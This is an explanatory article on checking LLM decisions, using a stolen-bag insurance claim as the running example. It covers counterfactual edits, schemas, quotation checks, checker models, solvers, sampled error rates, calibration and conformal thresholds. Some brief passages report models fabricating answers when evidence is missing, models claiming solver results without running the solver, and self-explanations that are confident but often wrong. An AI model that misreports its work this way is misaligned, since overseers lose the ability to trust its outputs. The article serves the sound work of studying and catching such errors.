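Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They studied only behaviours with causes that clean edits can reveal, but the tools would be most useful where no such edit exists. They barred the predictor from changing the prompt or the activations because that would amount to running the experiment, so the best achievable score is unknown. The activations may also contain the information needed for the predictions, but current tools may fail to extract it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide some evidence against this last possibility. Their improved autoencoder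 produced fewer false claims and did better on most tests, but it got no better at identifying whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different input.

### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both models improved substantially on new cases and came within 0.03 AUC of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations.

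The training also helped on a task it had not covered. Qwen3-8B was given its own answers to users who had stated an opinion and had to judge whether each answer would change without the opinion. Before training, it answered "yes" every time. Afterwards, it answered "yes" in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not. Qwen3.5-397B identified only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, up from none.

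But a different model, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well. The gains therefore seem to come from learning how Qwen3-8B tends to behave rather than from special access to its own workings. When the models were trained to explain their behaviour freely, their explanations helped weak LLMs predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

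### Testing the stolen-bag decision

For one disputed decision, the insurer should therefore edit the letter and rerun the model. This takes far fewer calls than computing a set of SHAP values and doesn't require access to the activations, which providers of hosted models generally don't offer. It can also correct a plausible explanation. When CHIVE examined a reasoning model that always picked the show *Phineas and Ferb* from a list, the model's written reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. Moving the show from the top of the list to the bottom reduced the number of responses that picked it from 30 of 30 to 4.

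Suppose the insurer runs the original letter 30 times, with the same model, prompt and settings as in production, and gets "yes" 18 times. It then changes one thing at a time. "Reported to my sister" gives 17 "yes" answers, "mentioned to the hotel" gives 3, and a bag worth 610 euros instead of 640 gives 19. These invented results would suggest that the answer depends on the word "reported". The insurer should then tell the model to check who received the report, and test the new instruction on the airline letter too.

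A difference of 15 percentage points between two versions could easily be chance, because with 30 runs per version and rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points. At temperature zero, nearly all 30 runs will agree, so the test shows only whether the label flips.

An edit's wording can also affect the result. When Karvonen and colleagues had another LLM redo CHIVE's edits from a short description, about a tenth of the results did not replicate. The insurer should try two or three wordings of any edit that seems decisive. The insurer also has to guess which edits are worth trying, whereas a program can list every minimal change that would flip a decision tree's answer.

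Activation tools may still help find causes outside the input. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, a natural-language autoencoder showed that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. But the tool may not have been essential. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to two older Claude models, and each included the right cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Generating the guesses took little effort, but confirming one required access to the training data, which an insurer using someone else's model does not have.

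## Fail-safe checks in rule systems and around LLMs

Editing the letter and rerunning the model may explain why the insurer paid for the stolen bag, but only after the money has gone. A fail-safe check acts before payment. It stops a decision or sends it to a person when something is missing, impossible or uncertain. In a rule system, these checks are just more rules. With an LLM, the insurer has to add them in layers around the model, and most layers would not catch the false police report.

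### Checks inside a rule system

A well-built rule system can contain at least five checks:

1. A closed set of outcomes. The insurer's program can return "pay", "reject" or "refer" and nothing else.
2. A branch for missing values, such as the "unknown" answer to each question in the seven-path tree.
3. Range limits. The seven-path tree has none, so it would pay a claim for a bag worth −640 euros, which is certainly "at most 1,000".
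4. A default of referral, so that a case nobody thought of goes to a person. A low confidence score can trigger the same default.
5. A test that every possible case meets exactly one rule.

Software for decision tables, which list one rule per row, often includes part of that last test. Camunda's tables are set to "unique" by default, according to its *DMN Hit Policy*. Laserfiche's *Unique Hit Policy* describes an editor that accepts a "unique" table only if no two rules overlap, meaning that no case satisfies the conditions of both. The insurer's rule as originally worded would fail this check because it gave some claims two outcomes.

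A decision table with no overlapping rules can still leave some cases without a rule. Silver notes in *DMN hit policy* that the DMN standard for decision tables does not require covering every case, though he considers doing so good practice. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) presents algorithms that find both overlapping and missing rules.

A learned tree has only some of these checks. It can return only outcomes that occur in its training data, and every case follows exactly one path. But *Decision Trees*, in the manual for the widely used free program scikit-learn, describes a tree as a "piecewise constant approximation", which means that it divides the possible values into regions and gives one answer for each. The outermost regions have no outer limit, so even a case unlike anything in the training data falls into a region and gets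 an answer. This is why the tree learned from ten old claims would approve a 20,000-euro watch.

Missing values can cause a worse error. Only some tree programs accept them. The GitHub bug report *Missing-values in RandomForest only during inference time* concerns scikit-learn's handling of a value that is missing only when the model is in use. The program sends the case down the branch that held the most training cases. Seven of the ten old claims had a police report, so a tree that did this would treat a claim as having a report when that was unknown, and could pay it.

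### Schemas and constrained decoding

The first check on an LLM's output usually uses a schema, a machine-readable description of the form that lists its fields, the type of each entry and the permitted values. A program compares the output with the schema and rejects a missing field, a date such as "early March" or a police report marked "probably", but it accepts any permitted value, whether or not it is correct. Constrained decoding enforces the schema as the model generates its output. Before each token, the program sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero and chooses among the rest.

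This prevents malformed forms, but it can distort the answer. With the invented scores for the bag, leaving "unknown" out of the schema would raise the probability of "yes" from 60% to 95%, even though the letter would be no clearer.

A schema can also help the model find the right values. Han and Jalagam (2025), in *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*, extracted more than 40 fields from leases and measured F1, a score that falls when a model misses values or enters wrong ones. Filling in a schema raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 0.39 to 0.48 but left Gemini 1.5 Flash's at 0.36.

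Still, other tests confirm that output can follow its schema and contain wrong values. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* and found that nearly all outputs followed the schema, while the best model got 83.0% of values right on ordinary text and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. Their scoring is strict, since "United States" counts as wrong where the answer key has "American". But in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), human annotators also changed 272 of the 858 values (31.7%) in 100 outputs that all complied with their schemas.

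A January 2026 endometriosis study by Li and colleagues shows which values tend to be wrong. A 20-billion-parameter model filled in a 185-field form from each of the 49 ultrasound reports.

| Type of field | Number of fields | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 | 97.3% |
| Number | 6 | 92.7% |
| Category | 157 | 77.3% |
| Text | 19 | 80.0% |

(Weighted by the number of fields, these figures average about 78%, while the study gives 86.0% for the whole form, so the breakdown probably leaves out some entries.)

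Errors in dates and numbers were mostly mechanical. For instance, the model might record only part of a three-dimensional measurement, which a program can detect from the empty fields. Errors in categories and text often came from negation or from matching a clinical term to the wrong entry in the list. For example, the model might enter "present" when the report reads "no nodule seen". The study's validation program standardised missing values, matched categories to a fixed vocabulary, and checked completeness and data types. "Present" would pass all of these checks, because the program compared entries with the permitted values and not with the report.

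Stressing the seven most important fields in the prompt raised accuracy from 87.0% to 88.8%, a small change compared with the variation between reports. The study covered one clinic and three fairly small models, and a larger model would probably make fewer such errors, but the remaining errors would still pass the check for the same reason. The insurer's police-report field is also categorical, so a wrong "yes" would pass because "yes" is a permitted value.

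### Range and cross-field rules

The next layer checks the completed form against the range limits of a rule system and rules that compare fields. It would reject a negative value or a theft dated after the letter. The form for the stolen bag passes, because 640 euros and 3 March are both plausible and correct.

A rule that requires supporting detail might work better. The insurer could add a field for the police station or reference number and send a clerk any claim that has "yes" for the police report but leaves the new field blank. The traveller's letter contains neither detail, so a correctly completed form would go to a clerk, but the model might write "hotel reception" in the new field. To reduce this risk, the insurer could accept only known police stations or reference numbers in the right format, though some claims with real reports would then also go to a clerk.

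### Requiring a quotation

If the LLM has to copy out the words in the letter that support each value on the form, a program can check the form against the letter by searching for those words. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives a typical set of rules. The code converts curly quotation marks and long dashes to their plain forms and collapses repeated spaces. It then keeps a quotation only if it has at least two words and eight characters and appears in the source as one unbroken passage. This check rejects invented and paraphrased quotations but accepts any genuine passage that is long enough.

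For the stolen bag, the LLM could quote "reported to the hotel". The letter contains that exact phrase, so the quotation is valid and the "yes" stands. The check shows where the model found its evidence, but not whether the evidence supports the answer.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines and back each claim with a quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For the best models, 72% to 78% of claims were fully supported. In one example, the claim was that a patient should take low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quotation included only the recommendation to take aspirin, not when to start.

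These figures mainly show that Claude quoted too little, not that most of its claims were wrong. When another LLM searched the guideline sections Claude had read, it found full support for enough of the remaining claims to raise the fully supported share to 85.1%. A sentence with several details also needs more support than a single value on a form. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, used an LLM to record traits of about 410,000 plants, aquatic species and pets. The quotation check rejected 9.46% of 10.8 million candidate values, about a hundred times as many as the check for permitted values and ranges. Wang then read 100 of the accepted quotations and judged that all supported their values. That is encouraging, but Wang was the only rater, and the sample left out the most safety-critical traits, such as toxicity.

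Rules about a quotation's content can make the check stricter. When a comparison of numbers concerns a particular year, the code in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* requires the quotation to name that year and no other. The insurer could require the quotation for "yes" to mention the police or a police document. "Reported to the hotel" would then fail, while "the police were no help" would pass. This rule reuses the old keyword search, which can now only reject the LLM's answer.

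The insurer also has to decide what happens after a quotation fails. Eicher and da Silva (2026), in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, used LLMs to code research articles. They changed 347 of 1,545 disputed labels from "yes" to "no" because the model deciding them could not copy out supporting text. The insurer's program should enter "unknown" instead, because a "no" would reject the claim.

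### Offering "unknown"

An explicit "unknown" rejects nothing itself. It relies on the model to choose it when the letter doesn't settle the question.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested how reliably models choose "insufficient evidence". Thirteen models saw a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and had to describe the reaction. They answered in prose, on a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", or on a form that required an answer. The table shows how often six of the models invented a reaction.

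| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form requiring an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 was almost always honest when the form included an option for an honest answer, but not when the form lacked one. Adding that option made little difference for the smaller open models, even when constrained decoding guaranteed that they could choose it. Haiku scored 0% on the strict form for a different reason. In all 40 trials, it refused to fill in the form and wrote an explanation instead. A program that expects a completed form would treat this as a crash, but if the insurer sends every unreadable output to a person, the refusal safely leads to human review.

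The results also depend on the subject. None of the three Claude models invented anything when the form included a question about a customer whose call had no transcript. In Wang's project, the LLM left 37.47% of values blank because it was instructed not to guess. An insurer therefore has to test its own model on its own form, with letters that contain the answer and letters that don't.

The stolen bag case is harder than Usman's because the letter contains something that looks like an answer. The insurer's form already allowed "unknown", but the model still entered "yes".

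### A second model as checker

A second LLM can check the completed form against the letter and reject values it classifies as unsupported. This is the only layer so far that can catch a misreading of "reported to the hotel", but the second LLM can also misread the phrase in the same way.

Han and Jalagam tested a grading LLM on commercial contracts in their October 2025 metadata study. The grader received the contract, the list of fields and the extractor's values, then scored each value and corrected those it rated as wrong. The grader's values matched the experts' labels in 80.5% of cases, compared with 73.3% for the extractor. On hard cases, the figures were 76.6% for the grader and 61.1% for the extractor. Han and Jalagam suggest that checking a proposed answer is easier than finding one.

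The grader and the extractor agreed in 86.3% of cases, which allows a rough estimate of their shared errors. The extractor was wrong in 26.7% of cases, but the two differed in only 13.7%. If a match is all or nothing, the grader must have accepted the extractor's wrong answer in at least 26.7 − 13.7 = 13.0% of cases, almost half of the extractor's errors. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in only about 5% of cases (0.267 × 0.195), even counting those where they gave different wrong answers. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the labels, since Han and Jalagam found labeling mistakes in this dataset. The grader was also given the extractor's answer, which may have influenced its own.

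Disagreement between the two models, however, is a useful warning. The grader was right 7.2 percentage points more often than the extractor, so the extractor was right in at most a quarter of their disagreements. A clerk who checked only those cases would mostly find real errors, but would miss errors the two models shared.

Adding more models helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. The ten judges are therefore equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more correlation between models from the same developer,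 which is a reason to use a checker from a different developer. However, it also found more correlation between models that are individually accurate.

Models from different developers can share errors too. Eicher and da Silva had a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model separately decide which articles to include in their review, and compared the results with a person's decisions. Both models wrongly excluded the same four of 38 suitable articles. The sample is small, but a system that sent articles to a person only when the models disagreed would have missed all four.

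For the bag, asking the checker a narrow question, such as "Does the letter say that anyone contacted the police?", would probably work better than asking it to review the whole form. The surrounding code should also treat a missing answer as a rejection. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, a finding does not count if the checking model returns no result or more than one result for it.

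### A formal solver

A formal solver, like the SAT solvers used to explain random forests, checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Suppose P is the content of the letter and H is the entry on the form. H follows from P if "P and not H" is impossible, and P contradicts H if "P and H" is impossible. If both combinations are possible, the letter doesn't establish whether the entry is true or false.

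For the stolen bag, P is "the traveller reported the theft to the hotel" and H is "there is a police report". P can be true whether H is true or false, so the solver returns neither "yes" nor "no", and the claim goes to a person.

But solvers can't read letters, so an LLM has to translate the text into logic first. If the LLM writes "the traveller reported the theft to the police", or adds the assumption that hotels always pass on such reports, the solver will correctly derive a "yes" from a false premise.

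In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with five LLMs on confidentiality agreements. In 12.1% to 30.4% of all test cases, the models, when asked directly, claimed that a statement followed from the contract when the contract left it open. With the solver, this fell to between 1.1% and 12.6%, but more valid conclusions were missed. Llama 3.1 8B missed a valid conclusion in 27.3% of cases with the solver, up from 4.2% without it. Overall accuracy with the solver ranged from 42.1% to 74.5%, partly because the LLMs sometimes wrote faulty solver code. The solver may still be worthwhile for an insurer, because a missed conclusion takes up some of a clerk's time, while a false one leads to a wrong payment.

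The models also sometimes reported a result as the solver's without running the solver. The insurer's own program should therefore run the solver and read its result directly.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to check an LLM's translation of legal rules into logic. The LLM translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. Rules that failed this test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. The method can still miss an error in the first translation. If "hotel" becomes "police" in that step, the English version will also contain "police", and the two logical versions will match.

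### Railway data: a solver decides and people review

In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, Lecomte and Germain (2026) use an LLM to write the rules instead of reading each case. The European Train Control System (ETCS) relies on data about tracks, speed limits and balises, which are transmitters on the track that send information to passing trains. Claude drafted formal rules from the official specifications, such as a minimum distance of five metres between two balises in the same group. A solver applies the rules to the data, and engineers review what Claude wrote. Lecomte and Germain work for CLEARSY, the company that makes the solver.

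The solver returns "OK" if the data satisfy a rule, "KO" if they break it, and "NONE" if the data contain nothing the rule applies to. On a test dataset with deliberate errors, 42 rules produced 28 OKs, 7 KOs and 7 NONEs, and every KO matched one of those errors. A separate NONE result is worth copying in other checks so that, for example, a quotation check that receives no quotation does not report success.

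People review eight kinds of material, including the link between each clause of the specification and its rule, the draft rules, and, before an engineer acts on it, any violation the solver finds. This review matters because a solver can't detect that a rule is wrong or missing. Of the 147 rules in the specifications, only 43 can be checked against the track data. The team had formalised 22 of them, along with 60 engineering and consistency rules of its own.

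There is still little evidence that these safeguards catch errors of meaning. Lecomte and Germain's main example is a well-formed scenario file, written by Claude, that failed to load in the railway simulator. They call the file semantically illegal, but the simulator rejected it because it lacked two checksums, which is closer to a formatting error. They say the tools or reviewers also caught rules with wrong distances and positions, but they have not yet published how many drafts the reviewers rejected.

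The arrangement has a practical advantage over the insurer's because engineers review a rule once, and the solver then applies it to every kilometre of track. An insurer could likewise have an LLM draft its range and cross-field rules and a claims expert approve them. But the railway data are already in a database, while the insurer's LLM has to read every new letter, and reviewing the rules doesn't correct a misreading.

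## Estimating error rates and choosing which cases a person reviews

The checks around the LLM let some misreadings through, and the insurer needs to know how many. A tester could run all 27 combinations of answers through the seven-path tree, but nobody can run every possible letter through the LLM. The LLM also has no readable rule that would let a tester work out its answers to untried letters. So the insurer has to draw a sample of real claims, have people establish the right answers, and count the mistakes to estimate the error rate across all claims of that kind.

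### What an error-free sample supports

Suppose a share p of all decisions is wrong, and a clerk checks n of them at random. Each decision has a chance of 1 − p of being right, so the chance that all n are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 10%, a sample of 24 would still contain no errors about 8% of the time. The usual convention is to rule out only those error rates that would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

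p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large samples this 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n.

Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, needed reference answers to test a system that extracts facts from clinical-trial protocols. A human annotator and two LLMs each produced a set of answers for 23 protocols. GPT-5 compared the three sets with the protocols and gave each item a final answer and a confidence score. Two human experts then excluded the 40 answers with the lowest confidence, checked a random 24 of the rest, and confirmed all 24.

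With no errors found in 24 checks, the 95% upper limit on the error rate of the reference answers is 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 11.7%. Babaeipour and colleagues estimate that these answers are about as accurate as those of two people working independently. They may be right, but 24 checks are far too few to show it. Their best extraction system scored 87.8% against the reference answers, so the error rate of the answers themselves could be nearly as high as the 12.2% they measured for the system.

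To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the insurer would need to check 299 cases and find no errors, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If the sample contains errors, the estimate has a margin on both sides. The 30 errors in the insurer's 1,000 old claims put the error rate at roughly 2% to 4%.

These calculations assume that the clerk picks cases at random and that one error doesn't make another more likely. Twenty-four fields from a few confusing documents are weaker evidence than 24 fields from 24 documents. The insurer also can't use the same claims both to improve the system and to certify it. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes engineers who edit a prompt, test it on cases labelled by experts, and repeat until it reaches a target. This is a sensible way to write a prompt, but if the insurer keeps editing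 until 299 test claims come out right, it has fitted the prompt to those claims and needs 299 new ones to support the 1% limit.

### Rare categories and subgroups

Suppose 1% of letters come with a police document in a foreign language. To show that the error rate for these letters is below 1%, the insurer again needs to check 299 of them and find no errors. It would have to go through about 29,900 letters to find that many. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten such letters.

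An overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a subgroup. The 30 errors in 1,000 claims might all come from 50 handwritten letters, making the error rate 60% for those letters and zero for the rest. Estimates for small subgroups are also less precise. If the sample contains 30 letters from one region and no errors among them, the error rate for that region could still be 9.5%.

If a program can recognise the difficult cases in advance, the insurer can check a larger share of them and correct for this when it estimates the error rate. Suppose the difficult cases are the 1,000 claims out of 10,000 that mention a hotel or an airline. Clerks check 300 of these and find 30 errors (10%), then check 300 of the other 9,000 and find 3 (1%). The error rate in the whole sample is 5.5% (33 out of 600), which is too high as an estimate for all claims because difficult claims make up half of the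 sample but only a tenth of all claims. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all claims gives 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a refined version of this method, used at Pinterest to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. Each item's chance of entering the daily sample depends on its views and on a risk score from another model, with a small minimum so that low-risk items can still appear. An LLM labels the sample, and the researchers divide each item's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. In a simulation, however, giving the risk score too much influence made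 the margin of error 2.9 times as wide as a moderate setting did, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

Rare categories also make a low error rate misleading. Suppose 1,000 of a million views (0.1%) go to content that breaks a policy. An LLM that detects 90% of violations finds 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless views, that adds 999 false alarms. More than half of the views it flags are then harmless, and the measured share of violating views is 0.19% instead of 0.1%, even though the LLM classifies about 99.9% of all views correctly. An insurer that uses an LLM to flag rare cases, such as suspected fraud, should therefore check how many of the flagged claims were flagged correctly.

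If the two error rates are known, one can correct the total. With r for the share of violations the LLM detects and f for the share of harmless views it wrongly flags, the estimate is:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this is (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), which recovers 0.1%. But the correction needs an accurate value of f, and measuring such a small rate requires checking very many harmless cases. It also corrects only the total, so each false alarm is still a wrong decision about one item.

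### Drift and retesting

A test measures the error rate for the system and the letters as they were at the time. An insurer that starts covering electric bicycles will receive letters unlike any in its old sample, and its error rate may change even if the software doesn't. Tian and colleagues warn of "silent quality regressions", in which decisions get worse unnoticed because nobody is measuring them.

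The insurer has to test again after changing the model or prompt, and the Pinterest data suggest how much such a change can affect detection rates. Dobi and colleagues compared several LLMs with a single trained human reviewer. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate for violations was 4 percentage points higher than the human's, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 14 points lower. Two configurations of GPT-5.4 differed by 10 points.

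Pinterest tests its system on a fixed set of expert-labelled cases, which allows direct comparison of any two versions, and on a random part of each day's sample, which people label afresh. An insurer needs both tests, because a fixed set can't show that the letters have changed, and a change in results on fresh samples could come from either the letters or the system. When Pinterest's daily figure jumps, the team first reruns the LLM on the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts, to check whether the labelling has changed rather than the content.

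### Errors in the answer key

All these estimates assume the human answer is correct. Dobi and colleagues also tested this assumption by comparing one reviewer with the majority vote of three, using experts' labels as the standard. The majority vote raised the F1 score by 3.4 percentage points in one policy area and 2.7 in another, so a single reviewer makes a fair number of mistakes that two other reviewers would have outvoted.

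Errors in the answer key can make the system's measured error rate too high or too low. Suppose the system is wrong on 3% of yes/no questions and the key is wrong on 2%. If their errors are unrelated, the measured rate is about 4.9%. If the key's errors all fall on questions the system also got wrong, the measured rate is only 1%, because their wrong answers match and are counted as correct.

The second case is more dangerous. In the stolen bag example, a clerk who thinks a report to the hotel is good enough will mark the LLM's "yes" as correct, and a second clerk trained by the first will probably agree. Tian and colleagues therefore measure how often reviewers agree with each other separately from how often they agree with experts. Low agreement among reviewers suggests an unclear policy or poor training, while high agreement on wrong answers suggests a shared misunderstanding.

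### Three sources of confidence scores

Error rates describe groups of decisions. To decide which individual claims a person should review, the insurer needs a score for each claim, and it can get three such scores from an LLM.

The probability of the chosen token is the most direct. In the invented example, "yes" had a probability of 60%. Alternatively, the prompt can ask the model to state its confidence, usually as a number from 0 to 100. Finally, the insurer can run the model several times and use the share of runs that give the most common answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* warns that the first two can differ, so that a model with reliable token probabilities may state its confidence badly, or the reverse. (The full reference is *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).)

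A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that answers scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten. The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average score|

If half the answers score 0.9 and 80% of those are right, while the other half score 0.6 and 60% of those are right, the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

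Good calibration alone doesn't make a score useful for choosing which cases to review. A system that is right 97% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.97 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't indicate which 3% to check. The scores help only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, and AUC measures how often they do.

### How well the scores work

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) asked 19 LLMs to classify texts and state their confidence. None of the providers' interfaces returned usable token probabilities. The table shows medians over 15 tasks, such as recognising emotions, persuasion and misinformation.

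| Model | Calibration error | Share of answers scored 0.9 or higher | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 25.9% | 86.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19.2% | 95.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.167 | 19.1% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76.3% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86.2% | 63.7% |

If an organisation accepted every answer scored 0.9 or higher, it would review most of Fable's answers and few of Luna's, but more than a third of the Luna answers it accepted would be wrong. The labels in these tasks are often debatable, so some answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings. Models would probably do better on plain facts.

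A model's calibration on one task is a poor predictor of its calibration on another. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for every permitted label instead of writing text. On a task about Indian English dialect, its calibration error was only 0.063. On a task about empathy, it gave 78% of its answers a score of at least 0.9, but only 38.3% of those answers were right, hardly more than the 37.1% of all its answers that were right. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking the scores on a small labelled set for each task before relying on them.

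For extraction, *Beyond Logprobs* compared all three kinds of score on fields that GPT-4o had read from invoices.

| Score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.245 | 0.705 |
| Stated confidence | 0.163 | 0.692 |
| Agreement across five runs | 0.075 | 0.744 |

Agreement was much better calibrated than the other two but only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Five runs allow very few different scores, which makes it hard to rank thousands of fields. Token probabilities may also be high when the model copies garbled text from a blurred scan, because they concern the text it is writing and not the quality of the scan.

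The paper's own method combines 40 measurements, including the legibility of the scan and a second reading with a different prompt, and reaches an AUC of 0.928. It also reports that if people review the 20% of fields with the lowest confidence, the rest are 99.1% accurate. That figure can't be right, because about 27% of all fields were wrong. Even if every reviewed field was an error, about 7 of every 80 unreviewed fields would still be wrong, so their accuracy could not exceed about 92%. The 99.1% may describe a smaller group of high-scoring fields.

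The clinical-trial study offers only weak evidence that GPT-5's confidence scores were informative. The experts confirmed 35 of the 40 least confident answers and all 24 of the others. If the scores were unrelated to errors, there would still be about a 9% chance that all five unconfirmed answers were among those 40.

### Setting the threshold

Selective review sends a case to a person when its score falls below a threshold. Conformal prediction is a way to set such a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. For a classifier, it works as follows:

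1. Take m cases with known answers that played no part in building the system.
2. For each case, calculate how badly the model did, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave the right label.
3. Sort these values from smallest to largest. For a guarantee of 1 − α, take the value in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new case, keep every label whose value is no higher than the threshold.

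With 99 old claims and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th value. Suppose it is 0.65, which means keeping every label with a probability of at least 35%. For the stolen bag, the insurer keeps "yes" (60%) and "unknown" (37%) and removes "no" (3%). If the insurer sends every claim with more than one remaining label to a person, a clerk will review this one.

The right label is guaranteed to be among those kept at least 90% of the time, provided the new claim is the same kind of case as the 99 old ones. Its value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the first 90. This holds for any model, though *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a poor or overconfident model can produce sets of labels of little use.

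The 90% is an average over all cases, so the error rate may be above 10% among the claims that skip review. Suppose 20 of 100 claims keep two labels, always including the right one, and the other 80 keep one. All ten permitted errors can then fall among the 80, giving the automatic decisions an error rate of 12.5%.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, therefore control the error rate of the accepted values directly. At the Singapore bank OCBC, they tested two models on invoices and advertising forms. They used labelled documents to choose the score a field needed to be accepted, so that, with a chosen level of confidence, at most 10% of accepted fields would be wrong. When the score was the model's stated confidence or its agreement across runs, the system could accept only 0.1% to 7.0% of fields. A score that also used the text's legibility, its position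 on the page, validation rules and a second model's answer raised this to 49% to 72%, depending on the dataset. When the error limit was 5%, the system could accept 28% to 68% of fields with this score.

Even 5% is a lot for a bank, and Jin and colleagues describe a single wrongly approved value as a critical error. Much of their improvement came from the layout of forms, and a traveller's letter has no such layout.

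### When the guarantee fails

Both methods assume that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability distribution (*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). A change in the mix of claims breaks this assumption, and *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) found that the standard method can then miss its target.

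Changing the model's settings can also break the guarantee, even if the claims stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) ran eight small models at four temperatures and in three number formats. They set thresholds under each combination, aiming to keep the right answer 90% of the time, and tested them at a temperature of 0.5 in a compact 4-bit format. On a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, thresholds set under the test settings kept the right answer 90.2% of the time, while those set under other settings kept it 63.9% of the time on average. On a benchmark of mobile phone commands, the average for thresholds from other settings stayed within a few points of the target.

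In the bag claim, for example, "unknown" has a probability of 37% at temperature 1 and passes the 35% mark. At temperature 0.5, the same scores give "yes" 73% and "unknown" 27%. If the insurer lowers the temperature and keeps the old threshold, only "yes" remains and the claim no longer goes to a clerk. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that calculating a threshold for every combination of settings and using the largest one restored the target in nearly all cases. It also kept more labels per case, which would mean more claims for the insurer to review.

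### How many errors remain

The benefit of selective review depends on how many errors fall among the selected cases and how many of those the reviewer catches. Suppose the insurer makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong. It sends the least confident 10% to clerks, and these 1,000 cases contain 40% of the errors, or 200. If the clerks catch 70% of the errors they see, they correct 140, and the number left is:

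500 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.7) = 360

All these figures are invented, and real catch rates vary widely. The table compares this way of using the clerks with others, assuming that they catch 70% of the errors they review whichever way they are used, and never change a right answer to a wrong one.

| Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 |
| 1,000 at random | 35 | 465 |
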